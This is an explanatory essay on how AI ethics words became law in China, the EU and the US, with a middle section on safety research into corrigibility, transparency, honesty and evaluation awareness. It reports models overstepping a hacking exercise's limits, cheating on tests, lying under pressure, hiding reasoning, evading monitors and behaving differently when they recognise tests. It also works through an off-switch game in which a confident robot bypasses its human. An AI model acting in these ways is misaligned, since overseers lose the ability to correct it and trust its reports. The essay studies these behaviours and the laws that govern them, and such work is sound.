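# How the words of AI ethics change meaning when they become law: controllable, transparent, truthful and human-centric in China, the EU and the United States

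## The ethics guidelines, the laws that followed, and how legal text binds

An AI ethics guideline states principles for artificial intelligence (AI) and carries no legal penalty. Governments, expert groups and companies wrote dozens of them in the late 2010s, and some demands recurred: people should be able to control AI systems, the systems should be transparent, their output should be accurate or true, and the technology should be "human-centric", meaning it should serve people. Legislators and regulators in China, the European Union and the United States have since codified these words, that is, written them into binding legal instruments.

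Words usually change in meaning when they are written into law. An ethics document can set out broad principles for everyone, but the drafters of a legal text have to specify who owes a duty and what counts as a breach, and they add qualifiers, exceptions and dates. Whether a company must do anything about "transparency" therefore depends less on the word than on the kind of text it appears in.

### The ethics documents

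The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018. The group presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after an open consultation on a first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The Commission's summary page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines break this down into seven requirements covering human agency and oversight, technical safety, privacy and data handling, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. They end with an assessment list meant mainly for developers and deployers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The term "human-centric" appears in the title of a communication the Commission issued the same day, *Building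 Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*. Gasparotti and Hoffmann's *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (2019) is a policy brief on that communication.

Nobody in Brussels was planning an AI statute when the group began its work. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, attributes the change to the legal gaps that the experts pointed out, pressure from civil society, and some companies' wish for legal certainty.

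The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. An expert group had met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and a committee then turned its output into a draft (OECD, 2019). The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness and safety; and accountability. They are non-binding but represent a political commitment by the countries that adhere, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *OECD updates AI principles* (2024) notes. The principles had 47 adherents, including the EU, when the OECD (2024) revised the text.

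China's Governance Principles for New Generation AI, also from 2019, contain eight principles, including that AI should be "safe and controllable". On 25 September 2021 the committee behind them, the National New Generation AI Governance Specialist Committee, published a more detailed document, *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021), or Ethical Norms for New Generation AI. Its six basic norms are to advance human well-being, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, ensure that AI is controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and raise ethical literacy. Eighteen further norms deal with managing, developing, supplying and using AI. The Norms apply to any person or organisation that does one of these things, but they set no sanction for a breach. The closing articles leave interpretation to the committee and invite ministries, companies and universities to write more specific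 rules of their own.

US Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, differs from the other texts. It sets nine principles for the AI that federal agencies use outside defence and national security, for instance that it should be accurate, understandable and transparent. The order binds the agencies because it is a presidential command, but they face no penalty if they fall short. It also imposes no duties on companies, so in substance it is close to the guidelines.

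Of the four words, "truthful" has the weakest basis in these documents, none of which has a heading for truthfulness. The Chinese Norms mention accuracy only as a quality of data, and they never use 真实, the usual word for "true" in Chinese content rules. Truthfulness entered law largely through other fields, such as the control of online content in China and consumer protection in the United States.

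### The binding instruments

The three jurisdictions then moved at different speeds and chose different legal forms. China's regulators issued a series of narrow rules, the EU passed one large statute, and the US federal government worked mostly through its own purchasing.

| Date | Instrument | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | | |
| March 2022 | Provisions on algorithmic recommendation | Regulate recommender systems and require many operators to file their algorithms |
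| January 2023 | Provisions on deep synthesis | Regulate synthetic media, including labels |
| August 2023 | Interim Measures for generative AI services | Set duties for services open to the public, including duties on the content they generate |
| September 2025 | Labelling measures and standard GB 45438-2025 | Require visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Adds an article on AI to a national statute |
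| **European Union** | | |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | Enters into force, with duties starting in stages |
| 2 February 2025 | Same | Bans certain practices; starts the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Same | Starts the duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | Amends the Act and postpones its high-risk rules |
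| 2 August 2026 | AI Act as amended | Starts most transparency duties and the Commission's enforcement against model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Same | Bans AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; extends machine-readable marking to older generators |
| 2 December 2027 | Same | Starts the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Same | Starts the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
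| **United States** | | |
| April 2025 | Budget-office memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Set rules for how agencies use and buy AI |
| July 2025 | Executive Order 14319 | Tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral |
| December 2025 | Budget-office memorandum M-26-04 | Tells agencies how to write those two principles into contracts |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report incidents |

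Much of what lawyers wrote about the AI Act's dates before the summer of 2026 is now wrong, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the requirements for high-risk systems. "High-risk" is the Act's term for systems in a listed set of uses or products, to which its strictest requirements apply. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the law firm Cooley counts a delay of 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 months for high-risk AI inside products. In the recitals, the legislators explain the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

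The Omnibus also clarified an exemption for older systems. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling that type and model under the old conditions as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to meet the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

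### Kinds of legal text

The preamble of an EU regulation contains recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the legislators' reasons. Recitals create no duties, but *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, explains that authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify a departure from the regulation's provisions. The seven requirements of 2019 appear in the EU AI Act's *Recital 27*, which describes them as "non-binding ethical principles".

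The articles are the operative provisions, the parts of a legal text that create a duty, a right or a penalty. They apply directly in every member state. Most duties in the AI Act fall on the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, or on the deployer, which uses it professionally. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of most other duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

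A harmonised standard is a technical document that spells out how to meet an article. The European standards bodies write it at the Commission's request, and no company has to follow it. The incentive to do so is the presumption of conformity. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that the burden of proof then shifts to the authorities, who must show that the system does not comply. A provider that doesn't follow the standard has to show for itself that its system meets the requirements. This gives the people who draft standards a good deal of power over what a word like "oversight" will mean in practice.

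So far, few harmonised standards exist that could support a presumption of conformity with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, covers how a provider organises its quality management. It took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standards on human oversight, transparency and accuracy were still in development that month. On 27 November, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about the drafting process, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*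 (2026).

Codes of practice look similar but are weaker. Providers can use a code to show how they comply, though it gives them no presumption of conformity. The Commission has endorsed one for general-purpose models, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed another on transparency.

In China, the rank of the issuing body matters most. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, which bind everyone within their scope and can carry heavy fines, up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases under the amended Cybersecurity Law. Ministries and agencies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China issue measures and provisions, which bind companies just as firmly. But where no higher law covers the matter, a 2021 State Council notice caps the fines a ministry can create at 100,000 yuan in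 ordinary cases. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, the authorities can also order a provider to suspend its service, which is often a greater threat than a fine.

Chinese national standards are either mandatory (GB) or recommended (GB/T). A company may not sell a product or provide a service that fails a GB standard. A GB/T standard binds only if a law or contract refers to it or the company publicly declares that it complies. For AI, however, a recommended standard can be hard to avoid in practice. Providers of public chatbots must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator, and those assessments used the criteria in the technical document that preceded GB/T 45654-2025, the standard on the security of generative AI. A company could decline to follow that document, but would then have struggled to get its service approved.

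American texts differ mainly in whom they can bind. A federal or state statute can bind private companies. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, and the Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business practices under a statute that long predates AI. An executive order binds only the executive branch. It usually ends with a clause saying that it creates no rights enforceable in court, and the next president can revoke it, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's main order on AI. A memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget turns an order or statute into instructions for agencies. Under one such memorandum, M-25-21, an agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices, but no one is fined.

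A principle in an executive order binds a company through a clause in its contract with a government agency. The vendor owes the duty to the agency, which can end the contract if the vendor does not fix a breach. Under Order 14319, the vendor must then pay to take the system out of service. The order imposes no duties on companies that sell nothing to the government.

### Five questions to put to a legal text

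Texts as different as these are hard to compare word for word. Five questions bring out what a given version of a word demands:

1. Who owes the duty?
2. Does it concern the system itself or the company's conduct?
3. Which qualifiers limit it?
4. How can anyone test compliance?
5. What does a breach cost?

A text sharpens a word if it adds a testable requirement on the property the word names, but hollows the word out if a company can meet that requirement without the property.

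Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, is a useful test case because the Omnibus has just rewritten it. AI literacy means roughly the skill and knowledge to use AI with awareness of its risks. The 2024 version required companies to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since July 2026, they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy".

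Providers and deployers still owe the duty under the new article. Cooley's summary describes the duty as shifting to one where the Commission and member states "support and facilitate" companies' efforts, but those words are in the second paragraph, and the first still puts an obligation on companies. Both the old and new versions concern conduct rather than a property of an AI system, but the old one tied the conduct to a result.

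Companies could already take into account what their staff know and where they will use the system. The amendment adds that no company has to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", which leaves little to test. Literacy is not among the ten subjects on which the Commission has requested standards. Companies will instead get practical examples from the Commission and recommendations from a board of member-state representatives. An inspector can ask whether there was any training, but it is hard to see how an inspector could object that nobody learned anything from it. By the definition above, the amendment therefore hollows out the word "literacy".

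The largest AI developers have a softer literacy duty under Article 4 than they had in 2025, but they now face a larger possible fine for ignoring it. Article 4 is not on the Act's list of duties that carry the €15 million or 3% ceiling, so national law sets the penalty for most companies. But the Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The companies behind those systems can now be fined up to that ceiling for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including those not on the list.

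## What safety researchers mean by the same words

To judge whether a legal text makes a word more precise or strips it of meaning, readers need to know what property the word names. AI safety researchers have tried to define these properties closely enough to test them, with mixed success. They now have a workable test for honesty, but only indirect tests for corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to be corrected) and no agreed test for "human-centric". "Transparent" has at least four different meanings.

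### Control and the off switch

A stop button makes a lawnmower controllable because the lawnmower does not resist being switched off. An AI system that makes plans may resist, since a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. Researchers therefore look for corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting or working around it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem formally and looked for a way to adjust a system's objective so that it would allow shutdown and otherwise behave as before. The best they could get was a system indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

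*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes a different approach. It describes a game between a robot and a human in which the robot moves first. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or presses the off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. A shutdown is worth zero to her, but the robot is unsure how good the action would be for her.

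As a made-up example, suppose the robot puts a 70% chance on the action being worth +40 to the human and a 30% chance on −60. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 on average. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28 on average. The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone, even without a separate rule about off switches.

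Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice 40% of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 28 − 0.4 × 18 = 9.6, slightly less than acting at once, and the robot bypasses her. A more confident robot tolerates far less human error:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Human's error rate | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 10 | 28 | Waits |
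| 70% | 40% | 10 | 9.6 | Bypasses the human |
| 99% | 0% | 39 | 39.6 | Waits |
| 99% | 5% | 39 | 37.6 | Bypasses the human |

The off switch is the same in every row. Whether the robot lets the human use it depends on the robot's confidence and its estimate of her judgement. An inspector could not learn either of these by examining the switch. A robot that is 99% sure but wrong would bypass the human when she needs the switch.

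Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reached a similar result for humans of limited rationality, finding that a system will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But designers have to limit that uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an under-confident robot is less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

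The game also covers only one decision, and the robot learns what is good for the human only from her choice. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to repeated choices between acting alone and asking a human. A bigger practical limitation is that developers don't build today's language models as robots of this kind, so the theorems guarantee nothing about them, and someone has to observe how they behave.

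In tests so far, AI models have sometimes exceeded the limits set for them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The exercise ran with internet access and without the safeguards on Anthropic's general releases, so the result does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. In other AISI tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of their 475 runs, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). These figures measure whether a model stays within its limits. Staying within limits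 is close to corrigibility, but a model that does so could still resist being shut down.

A stop button also helps only if someone notices when to press it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

### Four kinds of transparency

The developer of a model that screens job applications can publish documentation on the model's training data and test results. The employer can explain to a rejected applicant the model's output on their application. Researchers can study the model's internal processes, which is the aim of interpretability. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, people can read that text, known as the chain of thought.

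A company can provide any one of these without the others. Complete documentation of how engineers built a model may not explain how it reaches a decision. An explanation can also sound plausible and be wrong. For example, a company may tell a job applicant that she lacked experience when the model's output actually depended on her postcode. One way to check an explanation is to change the factor it cites and see whether the output changes.

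Interpretability has the most potential, but full interpretability remains far off. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by splitting them into understandable parts and describing how those parts produce behaviour. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text are improving. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, which Smith and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

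One of these translation tools, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns an internal state, a long list of numbers, into a description in words, and the second reconstructs the numbers from that description. The researchers trained both copies to make the reconstructed numbers match the originals. This training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked their findings with independent methods.

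Cammarata is more optimistic about full explanation, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In one early image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense, but ordinary design improvements raised the share that did to 99–100%. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to does not by itself explain why a model rejected a particular applicant.

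The chain of thought is much easier to read, but it may omit what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

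Both models are old now, but the problem persists. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the AISI incident in simulation. In its reasoning, the model often justified its actions by concluding, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

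Models also need to write out less of their reasoning than they used to. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. A law that required companies to keep and disclose the chain of thought would therefore yield less information over time, even if every company obeyed it.

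### Accuracy, truthfulness and honesty

Accuracy is the rate of correct outputs on a task. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues distinguished truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from honesty, which means stating what one believes. The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that gives this figure in reply to a neutral question, but writes "below 5%" in a press release because its user wants good news, is well informed but dishonest. A model that gives the rate as 4% whoever asks is honest, but its statement is false. An accuracy test that asks neutral questions would score the dishonest model higher.

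Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that separates the two. It has 1,500 examples, 500 of them held back to reveal whether developers have trained on the rest. Each example goes through these steps:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to make a false statement about a checkable fact.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no facts two indirect questions follow. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
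3. Another language model works out which version of the fact each answer commits to.
4. A program compares the statement with the belief, which gives honesty, and the belief with the true answer, which gives accuracy.

An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's belief, so evasive answers and answers from a model with no consistent belief are not lies. The pressure to lie takes six forms. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes some examples in which the model has private facts that its instructions encourage it to misrepresent, and others in which it has to defend a falsehood it has already told.

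Among ten well-known models, the share of examples in which the model lied ran from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). So a developer can't point to rising accuracy as evidence of honesty.

In MASK, a model's "belief" is the answer it gives consistently when it is not under pressure. MASK does not examine the model's internal states, but two checks suggest that its verdicts are still meaningful. The automated verdicts agreed with human labels in 86.4% of a validation sample. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched the verdicts 83.6% of the time. However, MASK covers only false statements, so a model that misleads by omission can still score well.

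The headline score also depends on whether evasions count as honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 73% if everything short of a lie counts, but no model in the paper's main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. A law that set a minimum score for "honesty" would have to specify which measure to use.

Newer results vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports scores of about 45% for the coding model CWM and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Scores fell when the graders looked only at final answers, not the reasoning. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% when researchers adjusted its internal activity as it wrote.

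It is less clear what a good MASK score predicts. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with their success as the deceiver in a multi-step game, and found no statistically significant relationship. Twelve models are too few to rule one out, and success in a game that calls for deception is a questionable measure of honesty. Still, the result matters because MASK tests single answers, while companies increasingly sell systems that work through long tasks.

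### Human-centric and aligned

The closest technical idea to "human-centric" is alignment. In its October analysis of the Mythos 5 incident, AISI (2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including staying within its limits. Researchers can test this for a particular task because somebody has set the task and the limits.

Doing what the user intends is a narrower idea than the one in the ethics guidelines. If an employer wants a hiring tool to screen out older applicants and it does, the tool acts as intended, but few people would call it human-centric. Other researchers therefore speak of alignment with human values, which raises the question of whose values count and who decides when they conflict. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that the human in their game could represent all of humanity. That would require a single measure of what is good for everyone,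 and there is no agreed way to construct one.

People's stated wishes, their choices and their long-term interests can also differ. A companion chatbot that users say they love and can't stop using fits their stated wishes and their choices, but it may be bad for their long-term interests. Researchers can measure parts of the idea, such as user satisfaction, unequal error rates or unauthorised actions. How much weight to give each part is a political question that they can't settle with more testing.

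### Models that recognise tests

All these measurements assume that a model behaves in use as it did in the test, but that assumption is getting weaker. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reported. The figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI also found that recent models evade monitoring in simulated tests more often than earlier ones.

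A model can internally treat a situation as a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a translation tool that revealed such cases in Claude Opus 4.6. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near US levels within months. This matters for China's security assessments of public chatbots.

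Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance and criticises Anthropic for reporting how often models recognise tests but little about how this changes their behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) offers some evidence of an effect. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

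Tests can also make models look worse than they are. In a larger comparison, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use at OpenAI. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. That fits peralice's experiment, where the added line also revealed what the benchmark measured.

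This is awkward for the law because a compliance test usually has a published purpose, so that companies know what they must pass, and the standard may be in a model's training data. A regulator who sees a pass can't tell how much of it comes from the model recognising the test, and can't correct for the error without knowing its direction. A failure is more informative, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning described the situation as simulated.

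Evidence from real use can fill part of the gap. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, distinguishes between auditing a model before release, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. A law that relies only on the audit depends most on the model behaving the same way in use as in testing.

The table sets out the property behind each word and how researchers currently measure it.

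| Word | Property | Current measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Corrigibility | Indirect: how often a model exceeds its limits in tests |
| Transparent | Documentation | Whether the required information is there and correct |
| Transparent | Explanation of one output | Whether changing the stated reason changes the output |
| Transparent | Interpretability | Partial: whether independent methods confirm a finding about the model's internals |
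| Transparent | Readable reasoning | How often the reasoning mentions a hint that changed the answer |
| Truthful | Accuracy | Share of answers that match known facts |
| Truthful | Honesty | MASK: how often a model contradicts its own belief under pressure |
| Human-centric | Alignment with human intentions or values | No agreed measure; tests cover parts, such as unauthorised actions |

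## Human-centric: purpose clauses, recitals and the duties attached to them

Researchers have no agreed measure of whether an AI system is human-centric, but EU legislators put the term in the first sentence of Article 1 of the AI Act. The term alone obliges nobody to do anything. In 2023 the European Parliament tried to give it more legal weight with a list of general principles for all AI systems, but that list ended up in the preamble. Each of the binding rules closest to the idea covers only part of it.

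### From the 2019 definition to Article 1

The glossary of the expert group's 2019 guidelines gives the fullest definition, and *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Krištofík, 2026) quotes it at length. A human-centric approach "strives to ensure that human values are central" to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI, through respect for fundamental rights, which the group based on human dignity. The definition also covers the natural environment, other living beings and future generations. Elsewhere, the group wrote that human-centric design "leaves meaningful opportunity for human choice". The Commission's Joint Research Centre later compared the glossaries in international and European policy documents and chose the group's glossary definition as the most useful for policymaking.

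The first recital of the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, by contrast, gave the purpose as improving the internal market, the EU's single trading area. Article 1 of the proposal had no statement of purpose. Parliament added one in the amendments it adopted on 14 June 2023 (European Parliament, 2024): to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" and to protect health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment, while supporting innovation. Parliament's version of Article 1 did not mention the internal market.

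Parliament then had to agree a text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. By November 2023, a draft compromise in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) put the internal market first and human-centric AI second. The final Act keeps that order, as the current wording in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 did not change the sentence.

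A nearby recital changed more. Parliament wanted it to state that AI "should not substitute human autonomy" and should primarily serve society and the common good. The compromise text of 21 January 2024, which the law firm Schönherr circulated as *AI-Act Draft* (2024), instead calls for AI to be "a tool for people, with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being". A system that takes decisions away from people but leaves them better off conflicts with Parliament's wording but may be compatible with the compromise text.

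The Council's Presidency, the member state chairing its meetings, expected little from the purpose clause. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), it called the clause's promise of protection a "high-level statement" and added that all later references to risk cover only health, safety and fundamental rights, as the Council had wanted. Article 1 includes democracy and the environment in fundamental rights, but the later provisions on risk do not list them separately.

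### How Parliament's principles became Recital 27

Before Parliament settled its position, the office of its two lead negotiators circulated an article of general principles for all AI models. According to cur.at's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*, the article was not meant to create new obligations, but technical standards and guidance would have to incorporate it.

Parliament adopted this as Article 4a. Under it, everyone in the supply chain, from providers to deployers, "shall make their best efforts" to follow six principles, which together promote "a coherent human-centric European approach". The six principles were all the requirements of the 2019 guidelines except accountability.

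The second paragraph greatly limited the effect of this. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would comply with the principles by meeting the Act's specific requirements. For other systems, companies could rely on existing provisions, standards or voluntary codes, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation". An authority probably could not have fined a shop under this article for using a recommendation system that did nothing to promote cultural diversity.

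The third paragraph might have had more effect. It required the Commission to include the principles in its requests for standards, and the standards bodies to treat them as "outcome-based objectives" for high-risk systems. Under such a standard, people would have to be able to control a system in practice, whereas a procedural standard might only require the provider to document how they are supposed to control it.

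It is not clear who proposed deleting the article. The Presidency's note of 24 November 2023 lists twelve political topics for the last round of talks. The general principles are not among them, which suggests negotiators had already dealt with the article at a lower level. The text of 21 January 2024 goes straight from Article 3 to Article 4b. The principles are in its Recital 14a, which became Recital 27 of the EU AI Act.

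| | Parliament's Article 4a | Recital 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | "shall make their best efforts" to follow the principles | "are encouraged to take into account, as appropriate," the principles |
| Human agency | AI systems "shall be developed and used as a tool that serves people" | According to the 2019 guidelines, the principle means that AI systems "are developed and used as a tool that serves people" |
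| Standards | The Commission "shall incorporate" the principles in its requests | Standards bodies may use the principles for voluntary standards |
| Number of principles | Six | Seven, with accountability restored |

The recital's definitions match Parliament's almost word for word, though the recital attributes them to the expert group. The wording softened again after January 2024, from principles that "should help ensure" trustworthy AI to principles that "are intended to help ensure" it.

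The move changed little for high-risk systems, because the specific requirements stayed in the articles. The Act mainly lost the compulsory route into standards and a provision that applied to every AI system. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it is of little use for a system that few of the Act's articles cover.

The Act has had a new, unrelated Article 4a since July 2026. It lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in AI systems. A reference to "Article 4a" can therefore mean either provision, depending on the date of the text.

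### The rules that protect choice, dignity and rights

The ban on manipulative AI comes closest to the guidelines' "meaningful opportunity for human choice". The Commission's proposal covered only "subliminal techniques" used to distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. Parliament made three changes, and the compromise kept them all. It added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour whatever their objective, and required that the technique appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken.

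Parliament also raised the threshold to "significant harm". If a companion chatbot pleaded with lonely users whenever they tried to log off, an authority would have to show that the technique is purposefully manipulative, that it impairs users' decisions and that significant harm follows or is likely. The provider need not have intended the harm, according to a recital in the Schönherr text. The same recital exempts common and lawful commercial practices, for example in advertising. Parliament's changes make the idea of human choice more precise, because an authority can investigate each element.

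The meaning of dignity became more exact in 2026, when the European Parliament and Council justified a new ban on AI-generated intimate images in the Omnibus partly by the victims' "human dignity, personal autonomy, integrity and private life". Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not market a system meant to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The recitals give refusal training and output filters as examples of safeguards. An inspector can test a generator by trying to produce the images. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make them.

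Parliament wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using the system. The Council's position included no such duty. In November 2023, the Presidency told member states that some form of the assessment was "absolutely necessary" for a deal with Parliament, and proposed making it "relatively light and easy to comply with".

The final duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city that screens job applicants with AI will therefore have to do an assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same tool will not. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of their data protection impact assessments. The AI Office has to supply a questionnaire.

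From December 2027, these deployers will have to describe the risks to the people affected and the steps the deployer will take if harm occurs, and then notify the authority. The article sets no level of risk above which a deployer must not use the system. A deployer can therefore meet this duty by thoroughly describing a system that serves people badly, though other laws, such as those against discrimination, may still prohibit its use.

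### Who has to be literate in AI

Parliament also introduced the duty on AI literacy, which it originally linked to "democratic control of AI systems". Under its version, the EU and member states would promote literacy among both companies and the people affected by AI. The negotiators dropped this provision and kept the one on companies' staff. An employer that uses AI in recruitment therefore owes no training to a rejected job applicant, even though she may need to understand the system more than the recruiter does.

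| Version | Duty |
|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Companies take measures "to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff |
| AI Act, 2024 | Companies do so "to their best extent" |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | The Commission and member states "encourage" companies to provide it |
| Parliament, March 2026 | Companies "support AI literacy of their staff" |
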